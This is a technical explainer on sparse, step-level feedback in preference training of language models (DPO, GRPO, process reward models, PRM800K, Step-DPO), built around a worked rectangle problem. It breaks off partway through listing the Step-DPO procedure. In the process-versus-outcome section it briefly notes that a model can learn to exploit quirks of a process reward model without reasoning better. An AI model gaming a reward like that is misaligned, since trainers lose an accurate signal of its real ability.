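# Sparse Feedback at Selected Decision Points in Preference Training of Language Models

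## How preference training works and what can be sparse in it

In preference training, developers collect pairs of outputs, mark the better one in each pair, and adjust a language model's parameters to make that kind of output more likely. This is part of post-training, which follows pretraining, where the model learns from a very large corpus to predict the next piece of text. Early preference training dealt mostly with short outputs, such as summaries and chat replies, which can reasonably be judged as a whole. A solution to a mathematics problem or a search through a dozen web pages has many steps, and a single bad step can make it fail. A trainer can judge such an output as a whole, judge every step, or judge only a few steps. Sparse feedback is feedback on chosen steps only. The steps worth choosing are decision points, where a different choice would noticeably change the chance of success.

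### Tokens, steps and trajectories

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) uses "token" and "word" almost interchangeably. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats.

A step is larger than a token, and its boundaries are a matter of convention. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treated each line of a written solution as one step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on its own line so that software could split the text. For agents, meaning models that use tools, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM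 Agents*, describe step $t$ by a state $s_t$ (the task and everything that has happened so far), an action $a_t$ (some reasoning and usually a tool call), and an observation $o_t$ (whatever the tool returns). The full sequence from prompt to final result is the trajectory. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list methods that merge neighbouring steps and one that divides the text according to the model's own confidence, so a figure such as "one step in six" depends partly on how the text is divided.

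A small example will serve throughout. The length of a rectangle is 3 cm more than twice its width, and its perimeter is 36 cm. What is its area? A model answers in six steps:

1. Call the width w, so the length is 2w + 3.
2. The perimeter gives 2(w + 2w + 3) = 36.
3. Dividing by 2 gives 3w + 3 = 36.
4. So 3w = 33 and w = 11.
5. The length is 2 × 11 + 3 = 25.
6. The area is 11 × 25 = 275.

Step three halves the left side of the equation but not the right. It should read 3w + 3 = 18, which gives a width of 5, a length of 13 and an area of 65. Steps four to six are awkward to grade because each follows correctly from the line above it and adds no new mistake.

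### Supervised fine-tuning

Before any comparison of outputs, developers usually train the model to reproduce good examples. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the notation that Li and colleagues use for agents, its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,\tau)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

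$\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gives action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $q$ is the task, $\tau$ is an example trajectory of $T$ steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is one and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the loss is small when the model gives every action in the example a high probability. The sum includes only the actions, so the model does not learn to imitate the web pages that its tools return.

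*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that each training method amounts to a weighted sum over tokens, which makes SFT easy to compare with the methods that follow. A positive weight raises a token's probability, a negative weight lowers it, and a larger weight changes it more. SFT gives every token a weight of 1, so a comma counts as much as the most important line of the solution, and no token can be treated as a mistake. The wrong rectangle solution therefore has to be left out of SFT.

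### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$. The verdict may come from a person, from another model, or from an automatic check of the final answer. To turn verdicts into something trainable, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every output has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference:

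$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They start from the goal that RLHF already pursues: the highest average reward, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the model and a frozen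 copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has an exact solution:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each output up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. It is a sum over every possible output, which is far too expensive to compute. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and the troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

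$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ now runs over the preference pairs. The quantity $h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is positive if the output is more likely under the current model than under the reference model, and negative if it is less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. At the start the two models are identical, so both values of $h_\theta$ are zero and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by increasing $h_\theta$ for the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can fall even while the preferred output becomes less likely, provided that $h_\theta$ falls faster for the rejected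 output. Rafailov and colleagues also point to a weight in the gradient, which determines each update. The weight is large for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly and shrinks as the ranking improves. In their experiments, a cruder version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

DPO gives every token in $y_w$ the same positive weight and every token in $y_l$ the negative of that weight, as Wang and colleagues note. But $y$ doesn't have to be a complete answer. Li and colleagues replace the prompt with a state $s_t$ and the two answers with two alternative actions, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) does the same for a reasoning step, given the steps before it. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that this is less a new kind of DPO than a way of building the dataset. They are right about the mathematics, and this also makes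 sparse feedback easy to try, because the steps can be chosen when building the dataset, without changing the training code.

### Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward

Reinforcement learning trains on outputs the model has just produced, whereas basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. With an outcome reward, the trainer gives one score to the whole trajectory, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) multiplies each token's update by an advantage, an estimate of how much that token raised or lowered the expected reward, and clips the update to limit how far the model moves at once. To estimate advantages, it trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the reward from any point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less compute because it does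 without the second model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of that answer.

Suppose that a group contains eight answers to the rectangle problem and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token of a right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each token of a wrong answer gets about −0.58. In the six-step solution above, "Call the width w" gets −0.58, the same as the botched division. If all eight answers open with that line and have the same length, its two positive and six negative advantages cancel. But real answers differ in wording and a group is small, so a sentence that contains no error can by chance occur only in failed attempts and take the full penalty. When all eight answers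 are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

### Outcome reward against process reward

A process reward scores each intermediate step. Having people read every step of every training run is impractical, so the scores generally come from a process reward model, which is trained on labelled examples to predict how good a step is. Preferences between complete answers are a form of outcome feedback, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) classifies them that way.

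Early comparisons did not clearly favor process rewards. On grade-school word problems, Uesato and colleagues found that a model rewarded for final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, against 22.3% for one that imitated human worked solutions. The reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% contained a faulty step when the model had learned from final answers alone, and 3.8% when it had trained against a process reward model. The raters often disagreed, though, and the 12.4% figure becomes 2.1% if both raters must see an error and 22.8% if one is enough. Surprisingly, reward models trained only on final-answer labels gave step scores that matched human step labels better than they matched the final-answer labels. Final-answer labels can evidently provide some information about steps, at least on simple problems.

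Lightman and colleagues moved to harder competition mathematics and collected 800,000 human labels on steps. Using their process reward model to pick the best of many sampled solutions solved 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, this method reached 72.9%, against 63.8% with an outcome-based model. In both tests, the reward model only chose among finished solutions, and the model that wrote them received no further training. Liu and colleagues conclude from later work that the advantage is less clear when process rewards are used in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better. One reason, which *VeriGate* (2026) also stresses, is that a model can learn to exploit quirks of the process reward model without reasoning any better.

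A step's score may record whether the step is correct, or it may estimate the step's value, which is the probability of eventual success from that point. These can differ because a correct step may not bring the model closer to a solution.

### Three different things called sparse

The word "sparse" turns up all over this literature, attached to three separate properties of a training method.

One use of "sparse" refers to when the reward arrives. Liu and colleagues call rewards that come only at the end "too sparse" to refine intermediate steps, and *VeriGate* presents process supervision as the remedy for "reward sparsity". Yet Wang and colleagues describe process rewards as arriving "sparsely", because only the last token of each step receives one. Both descriptions are accurate, since the first counts rewards per answer and the second counts them per token. "Late reward" would be a clearer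 name for a score that comes once, at the end.

The steps that supply feedback for training can also be sparse. Li and colleagues use a process reward model to score every step of a failed trajectory but train on only about 16% of the steps, which is sparse feedback in the strict sense. They also criticize "sparse and delayed reward signals" in reinforcement learning, but that criticism is about late rewards and is not an argument against training on few steps.

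The remaining property is which tokens are used to compute the update. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) keeps the outcome reward of a GRPO-style method, which does not judge steps individually. It computes the update from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, where the model's probabilities for the next token are most spread out.

A method can be sparse in one of these respects and dense in another, as the following table shows.

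| Method | Steps whose own verdict enters training | When the reward arrives | Tokens updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | None individually | One verdict on the finished answer | All, in both answers |
| GRPO with outcome reward, *DeepSeekMath* | None individually | At the end | All |
| GRPO with process reward, *DeepSeekMath* | Every step | After each step | All |
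| High-entropy training, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* | None individually | At the end | About 20% |
| DPO on critical steps, Li and colleagues | About 16%, chosen after scoring every step | At the end of a rollout from the step | Those of the chosen steps |

In the last row, Li and colleagues use the process reward model's scores only to pick candidate steps. They then test each candidate by replacing the step and letting the model continue from there, and they keep the candidate for training only if the final result is correct. The feedback therefore applies to a single step, but it can't be confirmed until the model reaches a final result.

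### The six steps under each kind of feedback

Whole-answer DPO would pair the faulty rectangle solution with a correct one, then raise the probability of the correct solution and lower that of the faulty one. This can also lower the probability of the faulty solution's sound setup in steps one and two. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) attribute DPO's limited benefit in long mathematical reasoning to its inability to pick out detailed errors. However, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so if both solutions open with two identical lines, those lines cancel out of the loss. The sound steps are penalized only when the two solutions word the same correct idea differently, as they usually do when a model writes each from scratch.

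A process reward on every step would be high for steps one and two and low for step three. The rewards for steps four to six depend on how steps are labeled. Uesato and colleagues label each step by whether everything so far is correct, so steps four to six are wrong along with step three. If the labels were for local validity, those steps would be correct, because 3w = 33 follows from 3w + 3 = 36. Lightman and colleagues stop labeling at the first wrong step, so they don't have to decide how to label the later ones.

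Even when every step has a score, the update to a step need not match its score. In the process version of GRPO, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. Suppose all six wrong answers in the earlier group of eight first go wrong at step three, and the steps get Uesato's labels, with +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. The six steps of a wrong answer then get advantages of −2, −3, −4, −3, −2 and −1, so the second step gets the same penalty as the fourth even though it is correct. The every-step version of DPO from Xu and colleagues has a milder form of this problem. It lowers the probability of low-scoring steps in the rejected answer most, but it also lowers the probability of the good ones.

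When feedback covers only step three, the problem and the first two steps form a fixed prompt. The loss is ordinary DPO on one pair of outputs, with "3w + 3 = 18" preferred and "3w + 3 = 36" rejected. It does not directly make steps one and two more or less likely. Steps four to six are not in the training example, so the model is not penalized for reasoning correctly from the false equation or trained to finish the solution from the true one.

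## Why a few decisions can carry most of the outcome

Training on step three alone makes sense only if that step caused most of what went wrong in the rectangle solution. Reinforcement learning has exact definitions for this kind of claim, and an old result about how much a trainer can lose by ignoring the other steps.

### Value and advantage

Write $V(s)$ for the value of a point in a trajectory, the current model's chance of eventual success from there. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is that chance once the model has also committed to action $a$, and the advantage is the difference:

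$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the step left the model better placed than its average choice at that point would have. When a model writes a solution without tools, adding a line leads to exactly one new state, so $Q$ for the line equals $V$ just after it. Let $V_0$ be the value of the bare problem and $V_t$ the value after step $t$. The advantage of step $t$ is then $A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$, and in the sum over all $T$ steps every intermediate value cancels:

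$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = (V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_T - V_{T-1}) = R - V_0$$

Here $R$ is the outcome reward, 1 or 0. The advantages along a trajectory therefore add up to the final outcome minus the starting value. An agent's outcome also depends on luck, because a search may return a useful page or a useless one, so the sum has an extra term for each tool result.

Suppose that a model solves the rectangle problem 60% of the time, which makes it better than the one in the earlier group of eight. Invented but plausible values for its failed attempt look like this:

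| Step | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| (the problem alone) | 0.60 | |
| 1. Call the width w | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2. 2(w + 2w + 3) = 36 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 3. 3w + 3 = 36 | 0.10 | −0.52 |
| 4. w = 11 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 5. The length is 25 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 6. The area is 275 | 0 | −0.02 |

Step three accounts for 0.52 of the 0.60 lost. The value after it is still 0.10 because the model sometimes checks its work and goes back. Steps four to six were hard to grade as right or wrong, but their advantages are easy to interpret. Each is slightly negative because the model carries on instead of catching the mistake, and together they reduce the value to zero.

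The telescoping sum holds for every trajectory, so it can't show by itself that a few steps dominate. A solution could also lose its 0.60 in sixty slips of 0.01. There is, however, a limit on large swings. $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the model's own choices, so at any point the advantages of those choices average to zero. This makes the advantages of different steps uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the outcome:

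$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t^2\right] = V_0\,(1 - V_0)$$

With $V_0 = 0.60$, the right side is 0.24 regardless of the number of steps. A step that moves the value by 0.3 accounts for 0.09 of that, so an attempt can contain at most 2.7 such steps on average, and big decisions must be rare. But a thousand steps that each move the value by about 0.015 would also account for the full 0.24, so the equation doesn't determine whether the outcome of a real solution depends on a few big decisions or many small ones.

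### What ignoring the other steps can cost

Training produces a second model, and the question is how much better it does than the first. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the standard result on this, now known as the performance difference lemma. Their version discounts later rewards. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* leaves the version for trajectories of fixed length as an exercise:

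$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(s_t, a_t) \sim \pi'}\big[A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Let $J$ be a model's overall success rate, $\pi$ the old model and $\pi'$ the new one. Suppose the new model writes solutions, and we score each step by how much it changes the old model's chance of succeeding from that point. The scores for one attempt add up to its outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the old model's chance of success at the start, because the intermediate values cancel. Averaging these totals over many attempts gives $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$.

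A bound for sparse feedback follows. Call the model that results from training at every step $\pi_{\text{full}}$. Let $\pi_{\text{sparse}}$ make the same choices as $\pi_{\text{full}}$ at the decision points and keep its old habits elsewhere. Now apply the lemma with $\pi_{\text{sparse}}$ as the baseline. At the decision points the two models choose alike, so the average advantage there is zero. Suppose that at each of the $H$ remaining steps no alternative would raise the success rate of $\pi_{\text{sparse}}$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Each of those steps then contributes at most $\varepsilon$, and

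$$J(\pi_{\text{full}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sparse}}) \le \varepsilon H$$

If the five other steps of the rectangle solution matter by at most 0.01 each, ignoring them lowers the chance of success by at most five percentage points. The bound becomes useless for long outputs. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 and 1,000 ignored tokens, it is 1, the whole range from certain failure to certain success. Counting steps instead of tokens doesn't help, because if those tokens form 40 lines of 25, each line could matter by 0.025, and 40 × 0.025 is also 1.

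Limiting feedback to a few tokens can also lose much of the possible improvement. If a model has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token, it succeeds about 37% of the time over 1,000 tokens. Removing the risk at any one token raises the success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, while removing it at every token raises the rate to 100%. Sparse feedback would barely help here because no token matters more than the others.

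Kakade and Langford also warned of what they called a "measure mismatch". The lemma averages over states that the new model visits, while a trainer looking for decision points can only sample from the old model. Once the model has learned to write 3w + 3 = 18, it has to solve an equation that never appeared in its failed attempts, so those attempts could not reveal a weakness in solving it. In Kakade and Langford's two-state example, the learner started out spending 20% of its time in one state. As it improved its behavior in the other, that share fell as low as one in ten million, and progress stalled on a long plateau. A list of decision points drawn up before training can go out of date in much the same way.

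### Important steps and improvable steps

An older measure of how much a decision matters comes from work on game-playing programs. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a trained program that teaches a beginner but may give advice only a fixed number of times. They observed that games have calmer and tenser moments, and measured the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst action:

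$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Clouse had already used the formula to approximate a learner's confidence, whereas Torrey and Taylor computed it from the teacher's fully trained action values. Its value peaked periodically in a typical game of Pac-Man. The effect of a given amount of advice on the student depended on when the teacher gave it.

Importance alone is a poor guide to where advice will help, because a student may already be about to make the right move. Torrey and Taylor therefore tried a variant in which the student announces each move in advance and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the move is wrong. They treated this as an upper bound on what a teacher could achieve, since a teacher can't normally see the student's next move.

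The rectangle problem has both kinds of important state. Suppose that halving the equation correctly leads to a value of 0.95 and halving it incorrectly leads to 0.10, so the importance of that step is 0.85. For the average to be 0.62, the model must halve correctly about 61% of the time, so always halving correctly would gain 0.33. The final multiplication in a correct solution, 5 × 13, is different. If an error there is fatal, the importance is close to 1, but a model that already multiplies correctly 99% of the time can gain only 0.01. The model with the 0.1% slips is an extreme case, with a potentially fatal choice at every token and almost nothing to gain at any one of them. A decision point is worth training on only if the choice is consequential and the model often gets it wrong. Li and colleagues use their replacement test to find such points.

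For language models, the formula also needs to be restricted to continuations the model might plausibly write. At nearly every position, a model could emit the marker that ends its output and leave the problem unanswered, so measuring the gap between best and worst over the whole vocabulary would make nearly every position look important. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, which is that a token's entropy caps how much the choice of that token can reveal about the final reward. A token the model was almost certain to write therefore can't explain much of the difference between its successes and its failures. High entropy doesn't guarantee that a choice matters, however. A model may be about equally likely to write "Call the width w" and "Let the width be w", even though the choice doesn't affect the outcome.

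### How much final results alone can reveal

Even if a few decisions matter most, a trainer might be able to find them without judging any step. Given enough attempts at the rectangle problem, those containing 3w + 3 = 36 would mostly fail and the others would mostly succeed, so simple statistics would identify that equation as the error. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves a formal version of this idea.

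The setting is a fixed dataset of $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps each, collected with some earlier policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ (a policy is any rule for choosing actions, and a language model is one). The data include a reward for every step under process supervision and only the total under outcome supervision. The proposed method takes a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, finds the one whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals, and uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting error in predicting how well another policy $\pi$ will do is at most a constant times

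$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

With outcome supervision, the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as in ordinary statistics, and grows only polynomially with the number of steps. In that sense, outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision.

The guarantee then depends on the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$, the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the data contain it. If $\pi$ does something that never occurs in the data, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee is empty. The proof's contribution is to use the ratio for single actions rather than whole trajectories. Suppose a trajectory has twenty choices, none of which affects the next situation, and $\pi$ doubles the probability of one option each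 time. The ratio for each of those options is 2, but the ratio for a trajectory made up of them is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

A fitted reward function could, in principle, assign too much reward to early steps and too little to later ones and still get every route's total right. This is hard when many routes pass through the same state, because the data then combine the same beginning with many endings, and an error in the beginning no longer cancels the errors in the endings.

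A language model's state is all of the text so far, so two solutions never share a state again once they differ by a word. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* acknowledges that in the usual token-level setting the single-action ratio essentially reduces to the ratio for whole trajectories, which can grow exponentially with length. The theorem is more reassuring for a robot that can reach the same position by several paths. The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome. Human labels such as those of Lightman and colleagues mark whether a step is correct and don't add up to a verdict on the final answer, so the theorem doesn't make them redundant.

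When the learner gathers its own data, the result is similar, with a clear exception. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that uses only final rewards. If a single distribution of data would cover every policy under consideration, the algorithm's guarantee is worse than that of a comparable algorithm with step rewards by a factor of only about $H$. But they also construct a family of two-step problems, with rewards that depend on $d$ features, where the number of attempts needed grows with $d^2$ given step rewards but exponentially in $d$ given only outcomes. Long trajectories are evidently not the only obstacle, because even the sum of two rewards can hide information that the separate rewards would reveal.

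These theorems compare feedback on every step with feedback on none, so they don't directly apply to feedback on a few. They do weaken the argument that steps must be judged because outcomes can never contain the necessary information. A better argument for judging steps is that it can take fewer attempts. A trainer might need a great many attempts to learn from outcomes alone that step three caused the failure, while a single judgment of that step could identify the error.

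*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also addresses how to score a step that a trainer has decided to judge. Using any policy's advantages as the step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged because, by the performance difference lemma, the expected sum of the advantages differs from the success rate only by a constant. Using action values instead can change the best policy. In one constructed problem, the policy that maximizes their sum falls at least a third short of the best achievable reward.

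The rectangle numbers show how that can happen. If the reward for each step is the value it leads to, the failed solution receives a total of 0.60 + 0.62 + 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.02 + 0 = 1.42, while a correct one-line answer receives only 1. If the reward is instead the advantage, or the change in value each step makes, the failed solution totals −0.60 and the correct one +0.40. A trainer should therefore reward the change in value, because rewarding the value itself encourages the model to add steps wherever its prospects look good.

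### Swapping tokens between two models

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides the most direct evidence on how many choices matter in practice. It compares a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. One version used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets the model move further from its starting point, and the other used SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 32 attempts at each problem.

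The researchers had a trained model write solutions, then measured how much its next-token probabilities differed from the base model's at every position. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. The measurement kept only the most likely tokens, up to 70% of the total probability, so it misses any disagreement about other tokens when both models give the same token more than 70%. This could account for part of the result, but the pattern held when the researchers estimated the full distributions.

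At the positions that changed, training mostly reordered tokens the base model already ranked highly. The trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of these cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

The size of a change in probabilities doesn't establish how much it affects the outcome, so Meng and colleagues tested the effect by replacing some of one model's tokens with the other's. In the forward experiment, the base model wrote the solution, but wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold, the trained model chose the next token and the base model continued from there. In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote the solution, with some tokens chosen by the base model. The researchers also capped the number of interventions and gradually raised the cap to see how accuracy changed. The next table gives the average number of tokens changed per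 answer, excluding cases where the intervening model picked the token the other model would have written.

| Test | RL method | Tokens inserted | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL into base | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base into RL | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL into base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
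| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base into RL | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL into base | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base into RL | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RL into base | 230 (6.47%) | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base into RL | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | below 4.5% |

Swapping fewer than 4% of the tokens raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to 25%, matching the SimpleRL model, and swapping 5% in the reverse direction brought the SimpleRL model's accuracy back down. The gains are more impressive than the losses because it is much harder to repair a solution by accident than to spoil one. On AIME 2025, the reverse swaps pushed accuracy below the base model's, so the mixing itself probably does some harm.

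These results are also much stronger than the $\varepsilon H$ bound guarantees. Meng and colleagues derive a bound of the same form, in which the divergence between the mixed text and the trained model's text is at most the threshold times the number of positions left unchanged. For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the threshold was 0.03 and the answers had roughly 900 such positions, so the bound is about 27, even though the divergence can't exceed 0.69. The small differences could have added up to a large one without violating the bound, but in the experiment they didn't.

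"A few decisions" may overstate how concentrated the gains are. Accuracy rose smoothly as the researchers allowed more swaps, so the gains came from many contributions and not from one line like step three. A small share of tokens also doesn't guarantee a small share of steps. The DAPO figure of 280 tokens is about one token in thirteen. If these were evenly spread, nearly every line of a solution would contain one, and a method that chose whole lines would choose most of them. They aren't evenly spread, since the divergence was highest on average near the start of an answer, but it also rose sharply at scattered points throughout.

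A careful reader of the solutions could have marked a wrong division but might not have spotted the tokens that mattered. Many of the swapped pairs looked interchangeable, and the base model's choices were mostly sensible in themselves but led to continuations that failed more often.

### Sparse changes from training on every token

Meng and colleagues also trained the same base model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using five passes over 42,000 example solutions. The resulting model diverged from the base model throughout the answer, at many more positions than the model trained with reinforcement learning did, and it more often favored tokens that the base model had ranked low. In a separate comparison with the same amount of data and number of training steps, SFT changed the 32-billion-parameter model's weights about 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did, and a 7-billion-parameter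 model's about seven times as much.

So not all fine-tuning produces sparse change, but the cause is less certain. The 42,000 examples came from a dataset distilled from another model, DeepSeek-R1, so some of the divergence may reflect that model's writing style. Reinforcement learning instead used text produced by the model being trained. The swapping experiments covered only models trained by reinforcement learning, and they do not show whether a small share of tokens would also account for most of what SFT achieves.

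The experiments don't prove that a trainer could update only the decisive tokens and skip the rest. The researchers found those tokens by comparing the base model with a finished model trained on every token, which nobody has at the start. The model also uses the same parameters for every token, so updates at seemingly unimportant positions may have helped produce the changes at the important ones. A proper test must restrict the updates during training, as *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* does with high-entropy tokens.

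Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two variants of DAPO. One gave extra weight to tokens whose probabilities had just shifted a lot, and the other gave those tokens less weight. Average accuracy on three competition tests was 42.5% with ordinary DAPO, 45.1% with the extra weight and 44.9% with the reduced weight. If all the useful learning happened at the fast-changing tokens, reducing their weight should have lowered accuracy. The weights never differed from the usual ones by more than 15%, so this was a mild test, but it gives no reason to think that the tokens that change most are the ones that most need training.

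## Judging only the first error or only marked passages

A trainer without a finished model to compare against can instead have a person or another model judge an output and point to the place that needs changing. In the rectangle solution, the judge would point to step three, and the trainer could build a preference pair there without estimating any values. However, the judge looks for mistakes, which are not always decision points.

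### People marking steps up to the first mistake

PRM800K is a public dataset of the 800,000 human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected in 2023. In late 2025 it was still the most widely used dataset of its kind, according to *ScalePRM* (2025). The labelers read solutions one step at a time. They knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them toward its route. A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In nearly all of the data collection, the task ended at the first negative step, so the faulty rectangle solution would get two positive labels, one negative label and no labels for steps four to six.

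Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. The first was to make a fair comparison with outcome feedback, which shows only that a wrong solution contains a mistake somewhere. Labels up to the first mistake add only its location, whereas labels on later steps would have given process feedback a further advantage. The second reason was labelling effort. Without an answer key, a person has to find a mistake to call a solution wrong, so recording its location takes little extra work. Neither reason implies that the later steps are useless for training.

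The full collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control items and unfinished work, the researchers trained on about 800,000 labels, roughly eleven for each of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To find the first error in a solution, a judge must assess every step before it, so the judge's work is much less sparse than the resulting feedback, which marks a single point in the text.

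In an earlier phase of the project, labelers saw several alternatives for each step, rated them all, and could write their own step if every alternative was bad. The researchers dropped this procedure after about 40,000 labels, 5% of the total. At many steps the alternatives were repetitive, and labelers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. Some solutions had long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made no progress. The repetitive alternatives are informal evidence that most steps are not decision points.

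Lightman and colleagues also chose which solutions to label. They preferred convincing wrong answers, which their current reward model rated highly but which ended in the wrong result. The reward model must be mistaken about at least one step in such a solution, so labeling that step should correct it. The faulty rectangle solution is a good candidate because five of its six lines look fine.

To measure the benefit, the researchers used their large reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. For each problem, a selector model scored 1,000 solutions by how convincing they were. The solutions chosen for labeling were 80% the most convincing wrong ones and 20% the most convincing of those remaining. Based on the slopes of the fitted trend lines, this method used labels about 2.6 times as efficiently as choosing solutions at random. The largest selected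 dataset fell slightly below its trend line, perhaps because it included a fifth of the available solutions. Retraining the selector during the process was unstable and brought no improvement.

### Step-DPO

PRM800K was used to train a reward model, which then chose among finished solutions. In Step-DPO, Lai and colleagues used the location of the first error to train the model that writes the solutions. They built each training example in three stages.

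1. The model solves problems with known answers, under a prompt that makes it number its steps. The researchers keep the solutions whose final answer is wrong.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks each step in order and stops at the first error, step $k$. This step becomes the rejected one.
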